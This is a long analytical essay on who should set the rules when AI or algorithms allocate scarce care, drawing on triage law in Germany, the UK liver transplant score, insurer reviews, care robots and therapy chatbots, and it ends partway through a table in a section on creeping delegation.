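A hospital has two free intensive care beds and four patients who need one. Its predictions are accurate.

| Patient | Survival with a bed | Survival without one | Years of life if the patient survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 8 |
| B | 50% | 15% | 50 |
| C | 60% | 10% | 20 |
| D | 95% | 60% | 30 |

A bed raises A's chance of survival by 60 percentage points, C's by 50, and B's and D's by 35 each, so to save the most lives, the hospital should choose A and C. To save the most years of life, it should multiply each gain by the years the patient would have left. A bed adds an expected 17.5 years for B, 10.5 for D, 10 for C and 4.8 for A, so the hospital should choose B and D. If it treats the sickest first, meaning those least likely to survive without a bed, it chooses B and C. If it prefers patients with the best chance of survival with a bed, it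 chooses A and D.

| Rule | Who gets the beds | Expected survivors among the four | Expected years of life gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives saved | A and C | 2.15 | 14.8 |
| Most life-years saved | B and D | 1.75 | 28.0 |
| Sickest first | B and C | 1.90 | 27.5 |
| Best chance with a bed | A and D | 2.00 | 15.3 |

Each patient gets a bed under only two of the four rules, although the predictions never change. A, who is probably old, could complain that counting years treats an old person's life as worth less. B could answer that A has already had the years B is asking for. C could object that the best-chance rule helps D, who would probably survive anyway.

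The hospital could also draw lots. Each patient would have an even chance of a bed, and on average 1.95 of the four would survive. With these numbers, that is more than under the sickest-first rule or the life-years rule. Another possible compromise is to choose B and C instead of B and D, which saves 0.15 more lives on average but loses half a year of expected life. A computer could search for such compromises, but somebody has to decide how many years a life is worth.

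### What better predictions change

The argument for letting AI make the predictions is strong. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compares the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases, where both had to ask questions and order tests to reach a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

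If real patients resembled those emergency cases, relying on the physicians alone would mean 33 more wrong diagnoses in every 100. The gap may be smaller in a real hospital, since generalists would refer many of the hardest cases to specialists, and real patients can be confused or leave things out. But the gap is large enough that a hospital with access to such a system would need a good reason not to use it.

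Each simulated case had a correct diagnosis, so the researchers could mark the answers. The two-bed problem has no such correct answer, but a better diagnosis can still change who gets a bed. Suppose an AI found that D's illness was milder than the doctors thought, and that D had a 90% chance of surviving without intensive care. A bed would then add only 1.5 years to D's expected life, so it would go to C instead under the life-years rule. D would still get a bed under the best-chance rule, even though it would hardly help.

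An AI might well point this out and argue for a different rule, perhaps more persuasively than a doctor could. People should listen to a good argument wherever it comes from, but being good at diagnosis doesn't give anyone the right to choose the rule.

Prediction and rule are also harder to separate than the example suggests, because choosing what to predict is part of choosing the rule. A model that predicts whether patients will leave intensive care alive is of little use to a hospital that wants to save the most years of life. If hospitals buy that model because it is easier to build than one that predicts how long patients will live, its developers will have helped to choose the rule.

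### Who may set the rule in Germany

Germans have argued since 2020 about who may set a triage rule. Their dispute is not about AI, but anyone who wanted AI to allocate intensive care beds would have to settle the same question.

When the Covid-19 pandemic began, Germany had no law on who should get a bed if there were too few. Doctors relied on non-binding recommendations from DIVI, the country's association for intensive care and emergency medicine. A group of people with disabilities took the matter to the Federal Constitutional Court. They feared that doctors would treat their disabilities as signs of frailty and give them lower priority. They also argued that parliament had to set the framework, because otherwise the people affected could not influence it.

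In its *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the legislature had violated the constitution by doing nothing. It had to ensure, as soon as possible, that nobody was disadvantaged in triage because of a disability. The court let the legislature choose whether to write criteria into law or regulate only the procedure, for example by requiring several people to take each decision. The legislature therefore did not have to write the ranking rule itself, even though German law generally reserves essential matters for parliament. Doctors remained responsible for the medical assessment of each patient.

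The judges also accepted a patient's chance of surviving the acute illness as a criterion, but warned that using long-term survival would regularly put people whose disability shortens their lives, or seems to, at the back of the queue. That warning counts heavily against the life-years rule.

The federal parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. The only criterion was a patient's current and short-term probability of survival (US Law Library of Congress, 2025). Doctors were not to consider disability, age or frailty. Two experienced doctors had to examine the patients independently and agree. The law also banned taking a bed from one patient to give it to another. It applied only to shortages at least partly caused by an infectious disease.

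In the two-bed example, this law comes closest to the best-chance rule, which favours A and D. The ban on taking beds away matters when patients arrive at different times. If B and C got the beds on Monday and A and D arrived on Tuesday, the hospital would have to turn A and D away despite their better prospects.

Fourteen doctors and the doctors' union Marburger Bund challenged the law as a restriction on their professional freedom. The Constitutional Court declared it void in an order published in November 2025, with two of the eight judges dissenting. The court held that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, which only a properly made law can do, and that the federal parliament had no power to make this one. By default, that power belongs to Germany's 16 states. The judges did not examine whether the criteria themselves were constitutional, and the duty the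 court imposed in 2021 still applies.

The court has ruled that a legislature must protect disabled people and that the federal parliament could not do so in this way. It has never ruled that doctors alone may set the rule, or that parliaments may not. Even governments had been unsure which legislature could act. In January 2022, Berlin's state government told a member of its parliament that only the federation could propose a triage law (Senat von Berlin, *Gesetzentwurf zur sogenannten Triage*, 2025).

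Some doctors think legislatures should not regulate triage at all. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the Hessian doctors' journal *Hessisches Ärzteblatt*, welcomed the ruling, arguing that a law can never regulate triage because every case needs its own medical and ethical judgment. The German Disability Council's *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (April 2026) took the opposite view, insisting that lawmakers must not delegate the legal limits on triage to medical societies or individual doctors, since preventing discrimination is not a medical skill.

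The doctors are right that no statute can determine whether C's lungs will recover. But a doctor who has to choose between C and D needs some rule, even if she never states it. If the law doesn't supply one, a patient's chances may depend on who is on duty. DIVI itself complained during the first case that the lack of legal certainty placed an "unbearable" burden on doctors.

The Disability Council's own proposal would forbid hospitals to compare the chances of patients who all have a real prospect of surviving intensive care. All four patients in the example have such a prospect, so the hospital would need some other method, such as drawing lots or treating people in order of arrival.

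In June 2026, four and a half years after the court had asked for action as soon as possible, the states' health ministers agreed, with no votes against, that disabled people and doctors needed a statute. According to the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), the conference's public minutes, they decided to commission a legal opinion on whether the states could pass one themselves or a federal law was needed.

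This delay is a fair objection to leaving such decisions to legislatures. It also makes delegating triage in the meantime risky. Doctors can work with vague guidance, but software that ranks patients needs an exact rule. Without a statute, the hospital or its supplier would have to write that rule.

### The British liver score

Since March 2018, Britain has used a formula to help decide who gets a liver transplant. When a suitable liver becomes available, the formula predicts how long each adult on the main waiting list would live with it and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Separate arrangements cover children, the most urgent cases and some other patients.

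The formula is a set of statistical models, much simpler than a modern AI system. But it uses 28 variables, too many for doctors or patients to work through in their heads, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* On the scale of delegation, the formula decides subject to a veto. Under the policy in force since October 2025, a surgeon may turn down a liver offered to a named patient but may not give it to someone else on her list.

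Experts chose the aim of the UK's system for allocating donor livers. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the service set up a working unit in 2013 to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later, the unit recommended ranking patients by how much they would benefit. Developers then built models from past records and simulated the results on patients the models had not seen (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*).

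The models behind such a score count survival only over the next five years, so an older patient can rank ahead of a younger one, even though the young usually have more years to gain. For example, a 30-year-old might live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old might live 1 year without and 13 with. A transplant would give the younger patient 27 extra years and the older one 12. Over the first five years, though, the younger patient gains only 2 years and the older one 4, so the older one comes first.

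The same cap would change who gets the beds in the two-bed example. All four patients can expect more than five years if they survive, so under the cap each survivor counts for five. The life-years rule then assigns the beds to A and C, who would not get them without the cap.

The developers used five years because they had no data for longer periods. A patient group pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In 2023, younger patients were waiting on average 156 days longer than patients over 60, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. One liver specialist told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

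Narayanan and colleagues point out that about 85% of patients survive five years after a liver transplant, so predicted survival with a new liver is similar for almost everyone and barely affects the ranking. The score mostly measures how soon someone would die without a transplant. As a result, a scheme that experts chose to maximise benefit works much like a sickest-first rule. Many people would defend such a rule, but the experts did not recommend it.

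The service says the scheme saves lives, and it probably does, but this is hard to establish from the service's own monitoring. In the years before the change, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the periods since, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Those periods include the pandemic, and the change also replaced regional sharing of livers with national sharing, which may have saved lives whatever formula the service used.

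The formula has also made plain errors in prediction. It predicted that patients with cancer would live longer without a transplant than otherwise similar patients without cancer, so for about three years they rarely received offers of livers. The service updated the models in October 2022. Better modelling could fix this kind of error, but it would not by itself determine how much a young patient's later years should count.

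Patients want a say in that. In April 2025, seven patient organisations, responding jointly to an official review of the scheme, asked the service to reconsider how it weighs age, put more emphasis on years gained after the fifth, and take account of quality of life on the waiting list (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). One patient described an itch so constant that she could barely sleep. The scheme already reserves about a tenth of the livers in its main adult group, chosen at random, for people with less common conditions like hers, which a survival score can miss.

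The German Disability Council, by contrast, wants to ban any assessment of quality of life in triage. The two demands are less opposed than they sound, because British patients want a poor quality of life on the waiting list to raise their priority, while disabled Germans fear that doctors will judge their quality of life to be poor and lower their priority. But a model builder told only to "include quality of life" could build a model that does either, depending on the sign of one coefficient.

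The scheme does well on revocability. During the first wave of the pandemic, the service suspended the ranking for 15 weeks, and transplant centres chose among their urgent patients themselves. Centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. These livers have accounted for about a quarter of transplants since 2018, so doctors keep practising the decision that the formula makes for other livers.

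It does less well on approval. The service discussed its principles with patient groups every year and asked for public comments, but a correct objection to the five-year cap changed nothing. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, at the end of 2025 the service's statisticians were still helping to evaluate changes arising from the review. Narayanan and colleagues think a health service should adopt this kind of reasoning only through a democratic process. They also note that the developers of the American kidney scheme consulted the public for a decade while a far worse system stayed in use.

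Parliament could decide whether the aim is to save lives, to save years of life or to help the sickest, and require the service to publish who gets livers at each age, though it could hardly vote on how many years of follow-up a model should use. With such a law, the patients who objected in 2015 could have shown that the formula did not follow it, instead of having to persuade the formula's developers that it was unfair.

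### Emergency departments

In an emergency department, most patients given lower priority are still treated after a wait, which makes a sickest-first rule easier to accept. Many American nurses sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1, for people who need immediate life-saving treatment, to level 5. A large share of patients end up at level 3, where the index gives little guidance about whom to see first.

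Scott Levin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested a machine-learning tool on this problem in 2018, using records of 172,726 visits. The tool rated 14,326 of the patients nurses had placed at level 3 as more urgent. Of these, 6.2% later needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% of level 3 patients overall. Hospitals have since used a commercial version, TriageGO, which suggests a level, but the nurse makes the decision.

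This is good evidence that AI can improve the prediction. But for every patient in that group who needed critical care or an emergency procedure, about 15 did not. Many of the 15 were still seriously ill, and moving them up may have been right, but it would also have made other people wait longer, perhaps in pain. Whoever sets the threshold at which the tool recommends a higher level is making a value judgment, like the benefits agency's *w*, about how many such delays are worth accepting to catch one more critical patient.

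The choice of what to predict matters here too. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so even accurate cost predictions gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

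A hospital can try a triage tool without legislation when everyone agrees that the sickest should come first and a nurse can still check the patient in person. It would need more authority to change that rule, for instance by letting patients who are quick to treat go ahead of sicker ones to shorten the average wait.

### Who may refuse to pay

Insurers also ration care, but they limit money rather than beds. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states in January 2026. Companies use AI to help review certain treatments, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Doctors can ask for approval before treatment or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. The trial is due to run until the end of 2031.

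Medicare has good reasons to check. Its spending on skin substitutes rose from $256 million in 2019 to over $10 billion in 2024, an increase that medical need can hardly explain, and unnecessary surgery harms patients as well as wasting money. Licensed clinicians have to make any refusal. But the companies receive a share of what their reviews save, adjusted for the quality of their work, so a company could earn money from a wrongful refusal that nobody challenges.

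Medicare's parent agency set up WISeR under a broad power to test new ways of paying for care, which Congress granted in 2010. Congress did not vote on WISeR itself. This is ordinary delegation to an agency, and a trial in six states is easier to reverse than a national scheme. But patients in those states can avoid the reviews only by leaving traditional Medicare, usually for a private plan that may well conduct similar reviews. An old and general grant of power is weak evidence of public approval when people cannot easily opt out and the reviewers gain from refusing.

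Texas and Arizona, like California, limit how private insurers refuse care as medically unnecessary. A 2025 Texas law forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make such a refusal "wholly or partly". An Arizona law that took effect in the summer of 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal personally, using independent medical judgment. Both are also WISeR states, but their laws do not bind Medicare. A Texan's protection against automated refusals can therefore change when she moves from private insurance to Medicare at 65.

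These laws mostly control who may refuse a treatment, and much less the rule that person applies. Suppose an insurer covers a nerve stimulator only after six months of other treatment, and a patient in severe pain asks for one after five. An AI system would refuse, and so might a conscientious physician with no power to make exceptions. If six months is too long, the patient needs a way to challenge whoever chose it.

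## Care of children, the sick and the old

A legislature has a weaker claim to decide who or what keeps an old person company than to decide whether machines may choose military targets. Armies answer to governments, but most care happens at home, between people who know each other, and families can choose a companion robot for themselves.

Care is also short of staff. Fetterolf et al. (2025) describe a growing need for care at home and in institutions, which companies increasingly offer to meet with monitoring systems, robots and digital companions. If a care home can't find enough workers, a rule against machines may leave residents in bed until somebody is free to wash them, whereas a government that is unsure about weapons that select human targets can often wait.

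Governments already shape a lot of care by paying for much of it, licensing nurseries and setting minimum numbers of staff. England, for example, requires nurseries to have at least one adult for every three children under two. If a nursery wanted an AI camera that watches sleeping babies to count towards that minimum, somebody would have to decide for every nursery in the country, and the babies could not consent.

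Since April 2024, Japan has allowed certain care homes for older people that use monitoring sensors and other technology to employ 0.9 care workers for every three residents instead of one. A home with 90 residents could have 27 care workers instead of 30. The home must first try the arrangement for at least three months and check that care has not suffered.

### Company, contact and pretence

*In the hands of machines?* (2006) is one of the earliest detailed cases against care robots. Robert Sparrow, who published his argument against autonomous weapons a year later, wrote it with Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant. They suspected that care homes would use robots to replace staff, whatever the designers intended, because staff accounted for 75% to 80% of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high needs.

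Suppose a care home resident has 60 minutes of contact with staff each day, and a robot takes over tasks that fill 20 of them. The home can keep all its staff, who then have 20 minutes to sit and talk with her, or it can cut staff by a third and leave her with 40 minutes of contact. If staff make up 75% of the home's costs, the cut saves a quarter of its budget, before it pays for the robots. Even a cleaning robot could do harm in this way, because for some isolated people the cleaner provides much of the day's conversation and listens when they say where they want the furniture.

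The evidence so far is more favourable to robots than this prediction. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024) that Japanese homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and kept them longer. They also used fewer restraints, and fewer of their residents had pressure sores. Homes that were already growing or well run may have been more likely to buy robots, so the robots may not have caused these differences. But Fetterolf et al. also report that the hope of replacing carers often goes unfulfilled, because the technology still needs people around it.

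Sparrow and Sparrow also object to robots as companions. A lonely woman may feel better when a robot seems pleased to see her, but they argue that in most cases this is only because she believes, perhaps half-consciously, that it cares about her, which it doesn't. People want to have friends, not just to believe they have them, which is why most would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that simulated a happier life. They conclude that the robot leaves her no better off and that whoever gave it to her has deceived her.

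This depends on what she believes about the machine. Someone can enjoy talking to a machine while knowing what it is, just as people cry over characters in novels. Sparrow and Sparrow compared that enjoyment to having an interesting view from the window, and doubted that it would last. In 2006 they wrote that no robot held a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours, but chatbots now do. The argument is strongest for young children and for people with dementia, who may not be able to keep in mind that the robot is a machine. The argument is not an objection to a robot that lifts someone out of bed, because the lift works whatever she thinks of the robot.

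Human carers can also be cold, hurried or cruel. *Care Robots, Crises of Capitalism, and the Limits of Human Caring* (2021) warns critics of robots not to rely on an idealised picture of the human carer. In a later paper, Sparrow accepts that people don't always treat the old with respect, but replies that this is widely recognised as a moral failing. That recognition gives a neglected resident grounds for complaint, though it does little to help her while the neglect is happening.

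The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2011) is more concerned with carers. In *Carebots and Caregivers*, she argues that caring for someone has moral value for the person who does it, and that robots could deprive people of this. A son who looks after his mother may learn patience and empathy, and come to see that he will need the same help one day. But Vallor also thinks robots could sustain caring, for instance by doing the heavy lifting so that the son can carry on without injuring his back.

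It would be wrong to refuse the mother a machine she prefers in order to make her son a better person. Vallor's argument is stronger when applied to a whole society. If machines did nearly all the caring, few people would know how to do it, and a public that later wanted human care back might have nobody to provide it.

### Sharing out the work of care

The political theorist Joan Tronto starts from the fact that everyone needs care at some point and somebody has to give it. Societies therefore always divide up the work, though often without discussion, and much of it goes to women, migrants and low-paid people. Her book *Caring Democracy* (2013) treats this as central to politics. Tronto (2014) defines democracy as allocating caring responsibilities and giving everyone an equal voice in how that is done. According to Ethics of Care's *Joan Tronto*, she admits that care and democracy can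 seem a poor match, because care usually involves unequal people and democracy treats everyone as an equal.

If Tronto is right, giving care work to AI changes who is responsible for what, so the people whose responsibilities change should have a say. In an interview, *Care ethics in theory and practice* (Parra Jounou and Tronto, 2024), she proposes asking how any policy change would affect care. Suppose a city wants to replace half its home visits with an AI that phones residents each morning. A budget office would count the wages saved and perhaps the falls missed. Anyone asking Tronto's question would also consider the daughter who has to drive over whenever the AI raises an alarm, the care worker who loses clients she has known for years, and the man whose only conversation of the day was the visit.

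This argument doesn't lead to a ban. Tronto stresses that even next-door neighbours want to give and receive care in different ways, so a single rule would leave some people with bad care. She also leaves it to citizens to decide how to share responsibilities. They could pay for more visits, or let AI handle the phone calls as long as the city spends the savings on longer visits.

Tronto distinguishes care, which is a relationship, from the delivery of services, but this distinction does not by itself rule out machines. A robot that brings lunch only delivers a service, but so does a worker who leaves the tray and rushes off. If a robot delivered the lunch, the worker might have time to sit down with the person. Whether workers get that time depends on how many of them the public is willing to pay for.

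Giving everyone involved in care an equal voice is harder than holding a vote in parliament, because many care workers are migrants who cannot vote in elections. Tronto has suggested giving citizenship to anyone in a care relationship with a citizen, but says hardly anybody likes the idea. A city could consult migrant carers without making them citizens.

Sparrow and Sparrow also end by proposing a collective decision, a deliberative poll in which a representative group of older people would spend time on the question, hear from roboticists and their critics, and then vote. They expect the group would reject most of the proposed uses. Their poll would leave the choice to the people who receive the care, whereas Tronto would also include those who provide it and those who pay for it.

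### When the alternative is nobody

Nicholas Jacobson, a researcher at Dartmouth College, has estimated that the United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A therapist who held 25 sessions a week and divided them equally among those people could see each one once every 64 weeks.

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Jacobson helped to develop, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale for those who had Therabot and 2.6 points for those who waited. Anxiety and eating problems also improved more with the chatbot.

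The trial is good evidence that Therabot helps more than waiting does. It doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because it had no group treated by a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations and contacted people who seemed to be in danger, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that people use alone.

The results for companionship are less encouraging. Fang and colleagues, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

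In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a trial of Paro, a robot seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. For ten weeks, some residents had sessions with Paro, some had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest had usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than the switched-off one, and those with the working seal showed more pleasure than those who had usual care. Agitation, measured by a standard questionnaire, did not differ between the groups. Both seals made residents' expressions less blank than usual care did, so a soft toy can provide some of the benefit with less deception.

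Some people would also rather be helped by a machine. A man who hates having a stranger help him on the toilet may prefer a robot because it isn't a person and can't think less of him. His belief about the robot is true, so Sparrow and Sparrow's complaint about deception doesn't apply. Lucas and colleagues found something similar in conversation. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), people talked to a virtual interviewer on a screen, and those who thought a computer controlled it were less afraid of revealing personal things than those who thought a human did.

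Sparrow and Sparrow acknowledge that older people in one study liked the nursing-home robot they tried, but suspect that people might like it less if a home installed it without asking their opinion.

They would also object to comparing a machine with a waiting list. They think researchers should ask older people to choose between robots and real alternatives, such as more expensive human care or shorter visits, rather than between robots and nothing. But the right comparison depends on who is choosing. A depressed man who can't get an appointment until spring has only the chatbot or nothing, and taking the chatbot away would be cruel. A legislature can pay for more therapists, so it has to compare the chatbot with whatever else the money would buy. If it looks only at trials that compare chatbots with a waiting list, it may come to see the wait as unavoidable.

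### What people say about 940 occupations

Many Americans would keep certain care jobs human even if AI did them better. In October 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School published a survey of 2,357 adults that covered 940 occupations (summarised in Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*). Each person rated ten occupations, first for AI as it was at the time and then for an imagined AI that outperformed people at a much lower cost (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, *Morally Repugnant AI?*, 2026).

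SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports that a majority supported automating 30% of occupations with existing AI, and 58% if the AI were better and cheaper. Most opposition was therefore about performance. But people still opposed automating some jobs, including those of clergy, childcare workers and therapists. They found automation morally repugnant in about 12% of occupations, among them funeral directors, athletes and artists. Using AI to assist workers had about 94% support even with existing AI.

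The 12% depends partly on the survey's size, because each occupation received only about 25 ratings. Friis and Riley counted an occupation as repugnant to automate only if the whole margin of error around its average score lay above 4, the midpoint of a seven-point scale. If an occupation's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.75, the margin would be about 0.7 either way, so its average would have to exceed 4.7. With more respondents, Friis and Riley would probably have found more occupations that people clearly object to automating, and more where people clearly accept it.

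The survey also asked about whole jobs, and people may judge individual tasks differently. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals about their own use of AI and found that they would use it for some tasks but not others. One lecturer would let AI suggest key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture. A parent might likewise accept an AI that detects when a child is choking, but not one that comforts the child when she cries.

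Surveys like this can show how common an objection is and whether better performance would remove it, but not whether the objection is right. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91% of the variation in how acceptable people found the uses. Dishonesty and lack of accountability are reasons a legislature could debate. Unnaturalness is a poor reason on its own, since many people once found test-tube babies unnatural too.

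Legislators should still take such attitudes seriously, because how people feel about care is part of what makes it good or bad. According to Downes and colleagues, Friis and Riley measured repugnance partly by asking people whether they would feel betrayed to discover AI in a given job. If most parents would feel that way about a nursery, a nursery that hid its use of AI would wrong them even if no child were harmed. This is a stronger argument for requiring nurseries to tell parents about AI than for banning its use.

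The answers may also change. Riley himself says that "maybe people won't be as comfortable when it actually starts happening". They could instead become more comfortable, as some people already seem to be with AI therapy.

### Nevada and Illinois ban AI therapy

In 2025 two American states passed laws against AI providing therapy. Nevada's governor signed its law on June 5, and it took effect on July 1, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). Illinois followed in August. The table lists the main provisions of the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*.

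| | Nevada | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | May not offer AI "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care, or claim that their AI can provide it | May not offer or advertise therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Therapists | May not use AI to provide care directly to a patient | May not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make its own therapeutic decisions or detect emotions |
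| What AI may do | Office work such as scheduling, billing and organising notes | Similar office work, and drafting treatment plans that a professional reviews and approves |
| What the law leaves alone | Self-help products that do not claim to provide professional care | Self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, peer support and religious counselling |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $15,000, though licensed therapists face professional discipline instead | $10,000 |

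Nevada also forbids public schools to use AI for the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. This fits the Harvard survey, in which school psychologist was among the jobs where people objected to AI despite its ability. The state's education department must write a policy on how those staff may use AI themselves, including a way to check whether the AI is accurate and effective.

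In both states, an elected body made a decision about a whole class of tasks and can reverse it, which is what supporters of public approval ask for. But the laws are strict enough that a therapist in either state could not offer her patients Therabot between sessions, even if she read every conversation. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the Nevada law could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. The Therabot trial makes this a serious objection. Neither law allows a chatbot to be approved on the basis of such a trial, so its developers would have to persuade the legislature to change the law.

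Therapists strongly influenced these decisions. Nevada's association of social workers (NASW-NV) says in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it "led the charge" for the state's law. It was worried about unregulated products that claimed to offer therapy without credentials or oversight, which is a good reason to act, but its members also compete with those products. Illinois openly included protecting providers' jobs among its aims, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). People who can't find a therapist have no comparable association to represent them.

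### The chatbots people already use

Nevada's ban covers AI "specifically programmed" for therapy, so it probably doesn't stop anyone from telling ChatGPT about a panic attack. Illinois's law is less clear. It defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, but limits therapeutic communication to clinical or professional settings. A general chatbot that comforts a user at home may not be covered.

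Many people turn to general chatbots when they are distressed. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025, and about 13% had asked generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those, 93% found the advice helpful. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

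McBain's survey predates both bans, so it can't show whether they drove anyone to general chatbots. But the bans do little to discourage people from using them, and they remove some of the alternatives. In Nevada, people can still get help from a general chatbot, but companies can't legally offer one designed for therapy, even if it has been tested on patients. The legislature seems to have expected people to turn to general chatbots, because it told the state to publish advice on using AI when seeking help with a mental health condition.

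Other states regulate what chatbots do and claim instead of banning AI therapy. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts what companies may do with users' information. California prohibits AI systems from implying that they are licensed health care providers, and its licensing boards can act on violations, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements* (2026) explains. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. The law's definition of a companion chatbot may well cover the general-purpose AI systems that people already confide in.

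## How delegation grows without anyone deciding on it

People in distress started confiding in general-purpose chatbots on their own, without any legislature deciding that they should. Institutions can come to depend on AI in a similar way. Creeping delegation is the growth of an AI system's role through small steps that no one presents as decisions to delegate.

Delegation at the benefits agency might begin with a tool that recommends an answer on each claim, which caseworkers may ignore. Most of the recommendations are good, so a year later a manager has the software fill in the recommended answer to save typing. Caseworkers get through claims faster, and the agency stops replacing those who leave. If it started with 500 caseworkers and 10% of those remaining leave each year, it has about 295 after five years, without dismissing anyone. They rarely work out a claim from the beginning any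 more. Then the vendor doubles its price. To decide a million claims a year by hand, each caseworker would have to handle about 3,400 instead of 2,000, and they are out of practice, so the agency pays the higher price.

The managers had a good reason for every step. Nobody asked whether AI should decide benefit claims, but by the end it decided most of them, because hurried staff seldom changed an answer already on the file.

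Employees can also start delegating work to AI without telling their managers. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that, in a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, people delegated consequential tasks in more than half. If most of an office's staff do this, the office has delegated the work, whatever its official policy.

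### Why sensible steps can add up badly

The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar process in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). Travellers to and from Ithaca, New York, increasingly drove or flew, which was reasonable on most days, and the town's railway lost money and stopped carrying passengers. But the railway was the only reliable way in and out of town in bad weather, and Kahn would have paid something to keep it. Travellers chose how to make each trip, but nobody asked them whether they wanted Ithaca to have a railway. The counselling service that lost its clients to an AI could close in the same way.

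Kahn's travellers each made a small choice that affected everyone else. The philosopher Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) shows that the same problem can arise for one person who bears all the consequences himself. A man wears a device that causes pain and has 1,000 settings above zero. Each week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so accepting always seems sensible. If he accepts every time, he ends up with $10 million and so much pain that he would give back all the money to be rid of it.

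Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look worthwhile when he gets there. The same advice would suit an agency that cares about its claimants if each step of delegation weakens its staff too little for anyone to notice.

An institution may find this advice harder to follow, because its idea of a reasonable stopping point can change along the way. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described "technological drift", in which people develop technologies for narrow purposes and the combined effects take society somewhere nobody chose. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they have. For example, if the agency's software can't take account of a claimant's explanation, managers may come to think that a good decision doesn't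 need one.

"Drift" can sound like an excuse. Nobody at the benefits agency made the overall decision, but particular people made each of the small ones. One manager changed the default, another stopped the hiring, and both could have asked what would follow.

### A model with ten steps

Suppose an agency can hand over a kind of work to AI in ten steps, and each step gains the agency $3 million. The total cost to the public after *n* steps is *n*²/2 million dollars, so each step costs the public more than the last. The early steps cost little because plenty of people can still catch mistakes or take the work back, but the later steps remove those people.

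| Steps taken | Agency's gain | Cost to the public | Net result | Public cost of the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
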